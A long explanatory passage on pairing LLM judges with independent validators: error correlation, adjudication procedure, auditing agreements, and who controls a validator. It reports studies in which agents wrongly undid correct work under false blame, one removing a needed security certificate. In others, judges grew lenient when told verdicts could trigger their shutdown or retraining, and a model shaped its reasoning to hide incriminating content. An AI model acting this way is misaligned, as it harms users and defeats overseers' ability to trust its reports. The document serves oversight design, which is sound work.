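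NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs*, part of the documentation for a software package, tries this on three LLMs that checked 281 pieces of arithmetic reasoning. For one judge, the solution was an accuracy of 103.6% on the correct pieces. The true figure was 97.7%, and the judges' errors were only weakly related. The documentation treats the impossible answer as an advantage, because it reveals that the assumption of independence has failed. But a plausible answer is no evidence of independence, because seven equations with seven unknowns leave no spare equation to test the assumption.

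With a fourth judge, there are 15 frequencies and only nine unknowns, so the team can check how well the solution fits. When Gun did this with the four models that read annual reports, the fit was poor, and every pair of models answered "yes" together more often than independent judges would, which suggests the models were dependent. But this check can't show how many errors all four models share, because in unlabelled data those errors look like correct answers.

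Capture–recapture needs only two judges and a person who checks the failures they report. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second group. If half of the second group have marks, the first catch probably included about half of the population. Software engineers have long used the same reasoning to estimate how many defects remain after two people have inspected a program. If the judges find n₁ and n₂ bad transcripts, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

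N = n₁ · n₂ / m

In the running example, each judge catches 160 bad transcripts. If their errors are independent, both catch the same 128, and the formula estimates the total number of bad transcripts as 160 × 160 / 128 = 200. Together the judges have found 192 different bad transcripts, so the team would correctly conclude that neither judge caught the other 8.

With an error correlation of 0.5, both judges catch the same 144, and the estimate falls to 178. Together they find 176, so the team would think they had missed only 2, when they had actually missed 24. If the validator copied the evaluator, both would catch the same 160, and the formula would give a total of 160, with none missed.

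False alarms push the estimate the other way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points to a similar problem in ecology, where an error in reading a genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again. Ghosts add to the number of animals caught but not to the overlap, so the population looks too large. If the team counted all 200 of each judge's fail verdicts in the independent case, with 130 in common, it would estimate 308 bad transcripts. Someone therefore needs to check all 270 transcripts that either judge failed and remove the false alarms before the team uses the formula.

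After that check, correlated errors usually make the estimate too low, so a team can treat it as a rough minimum. If it is well above the number of bad transcripts found so far, many have probably got past both judges. If the two numbers are close, the judges may have found nearly all the bad transcripts, or they may have missed the same ones. The team can find out which only by labeling some of the transcripts that both judges passed.

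## Interpreting and settling disagreements

Once a pipeline is running, the evaluator and validator will keep disagreeing about transcripts that have no reference label. If the right verdict is either a pass or a fail, one of the judges must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or why. The team needs to know why, because each cause has a different remedy.

### Why two judges disagree

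Suppose the evaluator passes a transcript in which the customer-service agent cancelled a reservation, and the validator fails it. There are five possible explanations.

| Cause | How it might arise here | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator error | The evaluator overlooked the fare class | A record or policy clause contradicts the evaluator's reasons |
| Validator error | The validator looked up the wrong reservation | A record or policy clause contradicts the validator's reasons |
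| Ambiguous scoring guide | The policy allows cancellation "within a day", which could mean 24 hours or the same calendar day | Both judges cite the same facts and the same clause, but read the clause differently |
| Different questions | The evaluator graded whether the customer got help, and the validator graded whether the policy allowed it | Each verdict is right for the question that judge answered |
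| Random variation | The evaluator passes this transcript on some runs and fails it on others | A judge's verdict changes when it sees the same input again |

Random variation is the easiest cause to test for, so the team should first rerun each judge on the disputed transcripts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, ran five LLM judges three times on the same items. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave different scores in at most about 2% of the comparisons between runs. GPT-6 Luna did so in 25% of comparisons when it scored summaries from 1 to 5, and in 9% when it gave pass/fail verdicts on medical conversations. If a judge's verdict changes between runs, the team still has to decide which verdict is right, because the judge's most frequent answer may be wrong.

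A judge can also reason correctly and then record the opposite verdict. In Han and Kim's preliminary checks, one criterion failed any response that asked the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a response asked such questions and should therefore fail, but marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving reasons, so the two judges agreed on a wrong verdict. Rewording the criterion so that "met" always means something good remedies this kind of error.

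### When the scoring guide allows both verdicts

If a rubric is ambiguous, judges often split the same way on every case of a certain kind. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes such a split in the grading of Thai bar exam essays. Three examiners and three LLM judges agreed on which citation a candidate had left out, but not on which score band the answer belonged in. On all three contested answers, one examiner chose the strict reading, the other two chose the generous one, and the LLM judges chose a band in between. The exam regulations didn't cover the point, so the paper attributes the variation to the rubric rather than the raters.

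A disputed item may have no single correct verdict. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate if an item can have more than one correct rating. Most evaluations make each rater choose one option and treat the majority's choice as the truth. Two raters who both consider an item borderline may then give opposite answers, which look the same as real disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every option they find reasonable. For a yes/no question, a team can get the same information by adding a "maybe" option for items where either answer is reasonable.

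They tested how much this matters with five LLMs that judged whether online comments were toxic. The human raters' data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method of choosing the judge that agrees most with the majority picked the best judge. At 30%, it picked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which matched people's decisions to allow or suppress a comment 55% of the time, while Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time. Nobody measured the true share, so the result shows only that the choice of judge can depend on how raters treat borderline cases.

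An adjudicator therefore needs a third option, "both defensible". If she chooses it for 20 of the 1,000 transcripts in the running example, the team can report the pass rate as a range two percentage points wide.

The team should also rewrite the clause, and disagreements can help locate it. Han and Kim had a model split three scoring guides into 75 criteria, find those on which the five judges disagreed most, and rewrite 23 of them. On news summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the disagreements had identified the right clauses. But the judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change, and on the other two datasets neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

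The model that rewrote the criteria didn't have the experts' ratings, so it couldn't determine which reading the experts had in mind. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, and using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses mean. For the customer-service agent, the person responsible for the airline's policy should decide what they mean.

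### When the judges answer different questions

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared a rule-based validator with human annotators. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendar, medical and retail tasks, so Gurram could recompute the correct result of each tool call. The validator checked which tools an agent called, what it entered, what changed as a result, and whether the values in its answer came from the correct tool results.

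Three annotators labelled 100 transcripts and all agreed on 91. But their reference answers only described the task, with phrases such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and did not give the correct temperature.

The validator could check 85 of these transcripts, and it disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. It failed 13 that they had passed and passed 5 that they had failed. Gurram then judged all 18 using the recomputed tool results. The evidence supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous, including one in which the agent had named an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

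In eight of the 18 cases, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. In four others, it correctly refused a request, such as booking a calendar slot that was already taken, but the annotators marked it wrong because the reference answer was written as if the booking had gone ahead.

The annotators judged whether an answer fitted a description, while the validator checked whether the answer was true. The annotators' high agreement with one another showed only that they had applied the same standard. The result somewhat favors the validator, because Gurram settled the cases with the same recomputed results that the validator uses. It also covers only the disagreements, so the other 67 transcripts may contain errors that the annotators and the validator shared.

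When two judges answer different questions, the team has to decide which question it wants answered. If it wants both answered, it should report two scores, because a single verdict would not show whether an agent broke the policy or was merely unhelpful.

### How to settle a disagreement

An adjudicator who knows which verdict came from the evaluator may favour that verdict because the evaluator is usually right, or favour the validator's because the validator's job is to find mistakes. The following procedure prevents this bias and gives the team a record of what caused each disagreement.

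1. The software hides the roles. It labels the verdicts A and B in random order and puts both sets of reasons into the same format. A database comparison may still be recognisable from its reasons, so the adjudicator first answers a neutral question, such as "Did the policy allow this cancellation?", before she reads either verdict.
2. The adjudicator checks the source evidence, which here means the customer's request, the full policy and the database records. She doesn't rely on a summary or on a quotation in one judge's reasons.
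3. She records a pass, a fail or "both defensible", and names the record or clause that decided the case.
4. She records the cause of the disagreement, using the five in the table above. The results of the reruns help her identify random variation.
5. The software restores the roles and counts the causes for each judge.

A stored answer key is not source evidence either. Gurram found that in 360 of 945 tasks, the benchmark's list of correct tool calls contradicted the request the agent had seen, for example by naming a different product. An adjudicator who trusted that list would have ruled against agents that did what the user asked.

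The team can use the counts to decide what to fix. If most evaluator errors involve fare classes, the team can add the fare class to the evaluator's input. If many disputes involve one clause, the clause probably needs rewriting. Adjudicators also make mistakes, so a second adjudicator should settle a random sample of the same cases without seeing the first one's decisions.

In the running example with independent errors, settling all 140 disagreements correctly fixes 70 of the evaluator's 80 errors and leaves 10. With an error correlation of 0.5, there are only 70 disagreements, so the adjudicator has half as much work, but settling them all correctly fixes only 35 errors and leaves 45.

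### Using a third judge as a tiebreaker

Human adjudicators are expensive, so some pipelines use another model to settle disagreements. In *DAFE*, Badshah and Sajjad (2025) had two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, check answers to factual questions against a reference answer. If the two models agreed, their verdict was final. If they disagreed, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the answer independently, and the majority verdict was used.

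The two models disagreed on up to 20% of answers to trivia questions and up to 44% of answers in a dataset that includes questions about recent events. On a set of ambiguous questions, calling the third judge raised the F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers, from 72.9 to 86.6 out of 100.

A third vote can't overturn a verdict on which the first two judges agree. Calling the third judge only for disagreements therefore gives the same majority verdicts as having all three judge every case, but takes 140 extra calls instead of 1,000 in the running example. The next table compares how many wrong verdicts remain under different ways of settling disagreements. In the table, the third judge has the same error rates as the other two, and its errors have the same correlation with each of theirs.

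| How the team settles disagreements | Wrong verdicts left, ρ = 0 | Wrong verdicts left, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the evaluator's verdict | 80 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 80 | 80 |
| Calls a third judge | 27 | 53 |
| Asks an adjudicator who is always right | 10 | 45 |

The last row contains only shared errors, which no method of settling disagreements can correct. When the errors are correlated, replacing the third judge with a perfect adjudicator removes just 8 more errors.

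Badshah and Sajjad's error analysis includes a mistake that could escape in this way. A question asked when two American football teams had last played each other. The answer being judged was a game in January 2023 and the reference answer was one in November 2024, but a judge wrote that the two matched and accepted the answer. Badshah and Sajjad found that judges tended to accept wrong answers to time-sensitive questions. If the first two judges both do so, the case never reaches the third.

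### Should the judges discuss the case?

The two judges could also exchange arguments until they agree, which might help if one has found a record that the other missed. But in the running example, discussion improves on the evaluator alone only if the judge that is right wins more than half of the disputes. If it wins three-quarters of them, 35 of the 140 disputes end in the wrong verdict. Adding the 10 shared errors gives a total of 45, compared with the 10 that the adjudicator would have left.

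When judges disagree, the one that is right may not prevail very often. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents defend correct work. In each of 365 tasks, an agent either inherited correct work or produced it, then received a message that falsely blamed the work for a later problem. The agent had evidence that supported the work but could not access the facts that would disprove the accusation. The correct response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

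Across 14 models, agents damaged their correct work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In one task, someone described as an infrastructure leader blamed an approved security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections to the site, but removed it anyway. When stronger models damaged work, they had often already found the evidence supporting it. On average, agents also made less use of the evidence for work they had just completed than for work they had inherited.

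An evaluator whose verdict is challenged is in a similar position, although it can usually check the challenge against the transcript or the database. Mao and colleagues also tested a rule requiring agents to have new, independently checkable evidence before undoing verified work. For two of the models, this reduced the share of runs with damage from 42% to 13%. But every accusation in the experiment was false, so the results can't show how often the rule would block a justified correction.

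Discussion is riskier still when it adds no new evidence. In *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, Gupta (2026) studied 16 copies of one record, 14 of them wrong. At each step, a language model read three reports based on these copies and rewrote one copy, without access to the original source. In separate tests on 96 records, GPT-4.1 mini chose the wrong value 95 times when two of the three reports were wrong, but only twice when one was. Following the majority is reasonable for a model with no other evidence, but it lets a wrong majority overwrite the remaining correct copies.

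Occasional corrections may not stop this. Gupta calculated what happens if a checker corrects copies chosen at random and the group then follows a pure majority rule. Nine checks are enough, on average, to bring the wrong copies down to about half, but the group then recovers only 52% of the time. Recovering 95% of the time takes 23 checks, more than the 16 copies, because some checks land on copies that are already correct. Gupta notes that reading the source once and overwriting every copy is better if the system allows it. Similarly, when an adjudicator overturns a verdict, an evaluation team should correct every summary, example and prompt that repeats the mistake.

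Discussion can still help prepare a case for the adjudicator. After the software locks both blind verdicts, each judge can point the other to specific records or clauses without stating its verdict or confidence. A judge may revise its verdict only if it cites evidence it had not used before. The case goes to the adjudicator even if the judges now agree, as it does whenever a judge revises a verdict after the reveal.

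### Auditing the agreements

Two judges can agree with each other more than either agrees with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found this pattern on all seven datasets in which judges gave scores on a scale. Agreement between judges makes a verdict more likely to be right but doesn't guarantee it.

Regularly auditing cases where the judges agree is the only way to find shared errors in live work. In the running example, independent judges agree on 860 transcripts and are both wrong on 10 of them, so a random check of 100 agreements would find about one error. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 930 transcripts and are both wrong on 45, so the same check would find about five.

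A single audit can only roughly separate these two cases. The team would find at most one error about 67% of the time if the judges' errors were independent, and about 4% of the time if the correlation were 0.5. Three errors would be hard to interpret, because that result has a probability of about 8% in the first case and 15% in the second. The team can combine several weeks of audits to get a clearer answer, as long as neither judge has changed during that period.

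The audited transcripts should go into the same queue as the disagreements. Since the adjudicator answers a neutral question before she sees any verdicts, she won't know at that point whether the judges agreed. If she knew they had agreed, she might accept their shared verdict too easily.

Auditing 100 agreements corrects only the errors in that sample, about 5 of the 45 in the correlated case. The audit is more useful for showing what those errors have in common. If three of the five involve a customer who never proved their identity, the team can search all the agreements for transcripts with no proof of identity and send them to the adjudicator.

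### Why targets and quotas fail

A manager who sees many disagreements may set an agreement target. With a 90% target in the running example, the manager would reject the validator with independent errors (86% agreement) and accept the one with an error correlation of 0.5 (93%), which exposes only half as many of the evaluator's misses. People can also reach the target by rewriting the scoring guide until the judges agree, as Han and Kim did, without bringing the verdicts any closer to experts' verdicts.

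Training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, showed a model eight versions of each chart, drawn in different styles from the same data, and asked the same question about each version. They then trained the model on its own most common answers, without telling it which were correct. They repeated this five times and tested the model on chart types it had not trained on. Its answers to the eight versions agreed more often after every run, but the accuracy of its majority answer fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. Where the most common answer had been wrong, training taught the model to give that answer more consistently.

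This experiment used one small model and measured its agreement with itself, not with another judge. Similar training improved accuracy in earlier research using ordinary photographs, so the effect isn't universal. Before this training, the more a model's eight answers agreed, the more likely its majority answer was to be right. But a team that adjusts its judges to agree more takes a similar risk, because it can raise their agreement without correcting the errors they share.

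A quota for dissent fails for the opposite reason. Suppose the team requires the validator with an error correlation of 0.5 to disagree on 140 transcripts, as an independent validator would. It already disagrees on 70, so it has to object to 70 of the 930 verdicts it would otherwise accept. Only 45 of those 930 are wrong, so if it chose at random, about 3 of the new objections would be right, and the adjudicator's workload would double. The validator might do better by objecting where it is least confident, but the team can send those cases to the audit without making the validator change its verdict.

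The team should instead track how many of the evaluator's known errors the validator exposes and how many errors the audits find. Neither number improves just because the validator agrees or objects more often. The team can use both numbers, along with the adjudicator's record of causes, to interpret its disagreement rate. In the table below, "low" and "high" are relative to the disagreement rate that the two judges' error rates would produce if their errors were independent. That rate is 14% in the running example.

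| Disagreement | What else the team finds | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Audits find several errors | The judges share errors | Give the validator different evidence, a different method or a different model |
| Low | Audits find almost no errors | Both judges may be doing better than their old error rates suggest | Measure the error rates again and keep auditing |
| About as expected | Each judge wins a fair share of the disputes, and audits find few errors | The validator is adding independent information | Keep the arrangement |
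| High | The evaluator wins nearly every dispute | The validator is too strict, too lenient or erratic | Repair or replace the validator |
| High | The validator wins nearly every dispute | The evaluator has a weakness | Repair the evaluator, or let the validator give the first verdict |
| High | Many disputes involve the same clause, and both verdicts are defensible | The scoring guide is ambiguous | Ask the guide's owner to choose a reading, then judge those cases again |
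| High | Each judge is right by its own standard | The judges are answering different questions | Choose one question, or report two scores |
| High | Verdicts often change on a rerun | One or both judges are unstable | Use the majority of several runs, or change the judge |

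## Deciding who controls the validator

A validator can have its own evidence, its own method and a low error correlation with the evaluator, and still have no effect on the outcome. Someone has to start it, choose its cases, write its prompt and decide what happens when it disagrees with the evaluator. If the team that built the subject system does all of this, it can make the validator ineffective without falsifying any verdicts. The team may do so unintentionally, because each step can look like ordinary maintenance.

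### How a team can neutralise its own validator

In the running example with independent errors, the validator exposes 32 of the evaluator's 40 misses. Suppose the team can validate only 500 of the 1,000 transcripts and chooses which ones. If the team leaves out the complicated cancellations, 30 of the 40 misses might fall in the unchecked half, and the validator would expose about 8. It would expose about 16 if the 500 transcripts were chosen at random.

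Selective reruns are harder to notice. A team might rerun the validator up to three times whenever it fails a transcript the evaluator passed, and keep the first pass. If the validator's errors are random from run to run, it will pass 59% of the evaluator's misses at least once in four runs. Shared misses then rise from 8 to about 24, as many as an error correlation of 0.5 would produce. The reruns also clear almost all of the validator's 38 false alarms on good transcripts that the evaluator passed, so the team can believe it is only removing noise. A fairer way to remove noise is to fix the number of runs in advance and take the majority result on every transcript, including those where the first run agreed with the evaluator.

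A team can also inflate its pass rate by accepting the validator's verdict only when it turns a fail into a pass. The two judges disagree on 140 transcripts, 70 in each direction. Under this rule, the only remaining fails are the 130 transcripts that both judges failed. The team reports a pass rate of 87% when the true rate is 80%. It also passes 72 of the 200 bad transcripts, compared with 40 if it had used the evaluator alone.

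A team can also influence the validator through its prompt. If the validator seems too strict, the team can tell it to overlook minor deviations from policy, and sometimes that is the right correction. But if the team keeps editing the prompt until the pass rate looks right, it has fitted the validator to its own expectations. Even a sentence in the prompt that gives no instruction about how to judge may shift the verdicts.

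### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges become more lenient when they are told the consequences of their verdicts. They collected 1,520 answers to questions from two safety benchmarks and one general-quality benchmark. The answers included good responses, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three open-weight judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

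The baseline prompt only told the judge that it was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a short notice about what the scores would cause:

- Models with consistently low scores would undergo retraining.
- Models with consistently low scores would be shut down permanently.
- Models with consistently high scores would go out to millions of users.

On average, all three notices made all three judges more lenient. The paper reports that the share of answers labelled unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the notice. Averaging its detailed results for the two safety benchmarks gives a smaller fall of 0.3 to 2.6 points. The largest single change came with the notice about millions of users, which the researchers had expected to make judges stricter. With that notice, DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3% of the subtly harmful answers from one benchmark unsafe, down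 from 33.1%. On the other safety benchmark, the same notice made DeepSeek-R1 slightly stricter on such answers.

The effect is therefore small and uneven. The detailed safety results cover 72 combinations of judge, notice, benchmark and type of answer. The judges became more lenient in 46 and stricter in 16, and did not change in 10. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because on one benchmark the judges also labelled fewer good answers unsafe. The experiment had no control notice of similar length that left out the consequences, so the extra text or the mention of a safety audit may have caused part of the shift.

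Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words about the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning will not reveal the bias. But the search may not have worked, because its list included ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence", which ought to turn up now and then in thousands of discussions of harmful requests.

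A validator doesn't need to know the consequences of a verdict to judge a transcript. Even weak evidence that knowing them biases verdicts is therefore enough reason to leave out of the prompt whether a fail will delay a launch, trigger retraining or cost someone a bonus. If a fail does block a release, the software that receives the verdict can enforce the block without the validator knowing. A human validator usually knows the consequences anyway, so it matters more who employs and rewards that person.

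### Rules that someone can check

The IEEE's definitions of managerial and financial independence, and Sion and April's versions for coding agents, describe who should not control a verifier. To apply them, a team needs rules that leave a record, so that an outsider can check whether the team followed them.

| Question | Rule | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the validator and chooses its cases? | A fixed schedule or someone outside the evaluated team starts it, on every output or a random sample | A log of every run, including crashes and repeats |
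| Who may change its prompt, model or criteria? | An owner outside the evaluated team, who retests it on labelled transcripts after each change | Dated versions, with the reason for each change |
| What does its owner's reward depend on? | Accuracy in audits, and never the pass rate, the launch date or the number of objections | The owner's written objectives or contract |
| Does a dissent block the result? | Nobody publishes or acts on the disputed result until the adjudicator has settled it | The time of each dissent, decision and release |
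| Who may override a dissent? | A named person outside the evaluated team | The original verdicts, the evidence, the reason and the person's name |

Sion and April add that a verifier should demonstrate faults but never repair them, because repairing them would make it a second builder with a builder's incentives. Likewise, a validator that rewrites the agent's reply would then be judging its own work.

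The override rule is necessary because validators are often wrong. In the running example, 38 of the validator's 70 objections to the evaluator's passes are false alarms, so a team that could never overrule it would reject many good transcripts. Sion and April's own tests would have blocked correct programs in most of their runs. They recommend showing the person who decides on a release the evidence, including which tests the builder disputes and why, rather than just an instruction to block.

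A log of overrides also reveals when a team overrules the validator selectively. In the example with the inflated pass rate, the log would show that the team dismissed all 70 objections to passes and accepted all 70 objections to fails.

Small teams may not be able to follow every rule. Two engineers can own each other's validators, but they still share a manager and a deadline. Sion and April suggest requiring stronger evidence where the risk is greater. A team could likewise have an outsider control the validator for decisions about payments but not the one for the tone of a reply.

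### What a claim of independence should disclose

Readers of published evaluations can seldom tell who controlled the validator. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reviewed 63 public artifacts: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. One person coded each artifact for several functions as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. Validator independence counted as present only if there was evidence that the checker was separate from the component that acted, or that it used meaningfully different evidence. A second call to the same model did not automatically qualify.

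Independence was clear in 4 artifacts, partial in 36, unclear in 20, absent in 2 and not applicable in 1. By comparison, 40 artifacts clearly described the agent's tools and 37 clearly described its activity records. Many of the partial cases mentioned validation without specifying what evidence the validator used.

These counts don't show how common independent validators are. The reviewers chose artifacts for their detailed descriptions, no second coder checked the labels, and developers may have controls they don't publish. The review also uses "validator" for anything that checks an agent's work, including a first evaluator. Few of the artifacts clearly documented even the first evaluator's independence, so a reader is unlikely to learn much from them about a second judge.

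The paper recommends that whenever developers call something "verified", they state what the validator is, what evidence it uses, how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on, and what happens when a check fails.

In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) propose stricter rules for records of decisions that involve AI. A claim of independent verification must name whoever produced the decision and whoever controls the verifier, and it must carry a signature or similar proof from the verifier. If one administration controls both, the developer must label the check non-independent, which Ku and Siddiqui treat as a different kind of claim rather than a weaker grade of independence.

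They also explain why a record has to contain more than the model's name. Among 22 retired models from three providers, the median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, so nobody may be able to rerun a validator when a dispute arises. A successor may not give the same verdicts. Groq, a company that hosts models, recommends GPT-OSS 120B as one replacement for Llama 3.3 70B, but the two models gave opposite decisions on 19 of 50 test cases. (They ran with different settings, which may explain some of the difference.)

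For an evaluation with a validator, a useful disclosure would therefore include:

- the validator's exact model version and prompt, or the person's qualifications
- what evidence each judge received, and whether the validator's first verdict was blind
- who controls the validator, and any manager, budget or incentive it shares with the evaluated team
- how many cases it checked and who selected them
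- its miss and false-alarm rates, the shared misses, and the number of reference labels behind them
- how many dissents it raised, and how many of them someone overrode in each direction

The team should keep the raw verdicts as well, since these will still be available after the model has gone.

### How one developer checked its graders

AI developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit in which one model runs simulated scenarios on the model being tested and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behaviour. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of an outside summary of the card, each model is tested in 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios.

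Anthropic also tested whether Claude models give higher scores to transcripts when told that Claude wrote them. *Section 4b* of the same summary reports a bias of under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and a larger bias for Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a good reason not to use Haiku as the judge. But the test measures only the effect of an author's name, so a judge could pass it and still overlook the same failures as the subject system. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later card, objects that the evaluators came largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

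In a second check, expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports on software vulnerabilities. According to WaveSpeedAI, they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This is closer to a test against reference labels, but its value depends on whether the contractors rated each report before they saw the model's rating. The two percentages also don't show whether the model tended to rate flaws too low.

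Under the rules above, the audit's main weakness is Anthropic's control over it. Anthropic built the system being audited, ran the audit and published the results. Ku and Siddiqui's rule would require Anthropic to label the audit non-independent, even if every score were correct.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates two of the rules. OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model before OpenAI's own staff use it widely. The card's dated change log records that OpenAI revised some health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. But to find misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work, OpenAI judged the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The card reports that GPT-6 Astra can control this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model therefore has some control over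 the grader's evidence, and moving the grader to another department would not change that. A validator that reads records of the model's actions would depend less on what the model writes in its reasoning.

### Outside audits

An outside reviewer can examine a developer's conclusions without running a validator. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the public and nonpublic evidence METR used. The review also notes that Anthropic based its conclusion about the model's capabilities mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on insiders.

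In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. These are companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that develop the models that require the most computation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in the United States.

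The law's rules on financial independence are much like those in the table. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of the documents the law requires it to publish, but can forbid copying and note-taking. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and publishes the report with redactions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to have both the technical expertise and the independence the law requires.

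A validator checks the verdict on one output, ideally before anyone relies on it, while the auditor checks once a year whether the company has complied with the law. The audit provision doesn't require the auditor to regrade outputs, so a developer could pass the audit even if its evaluator and validator missed many of the same errors. But the auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. With the run log and the override log, an auditor could also detect something a validator can't, such as that someone switched the validator off for a week or overruled all of its objections.
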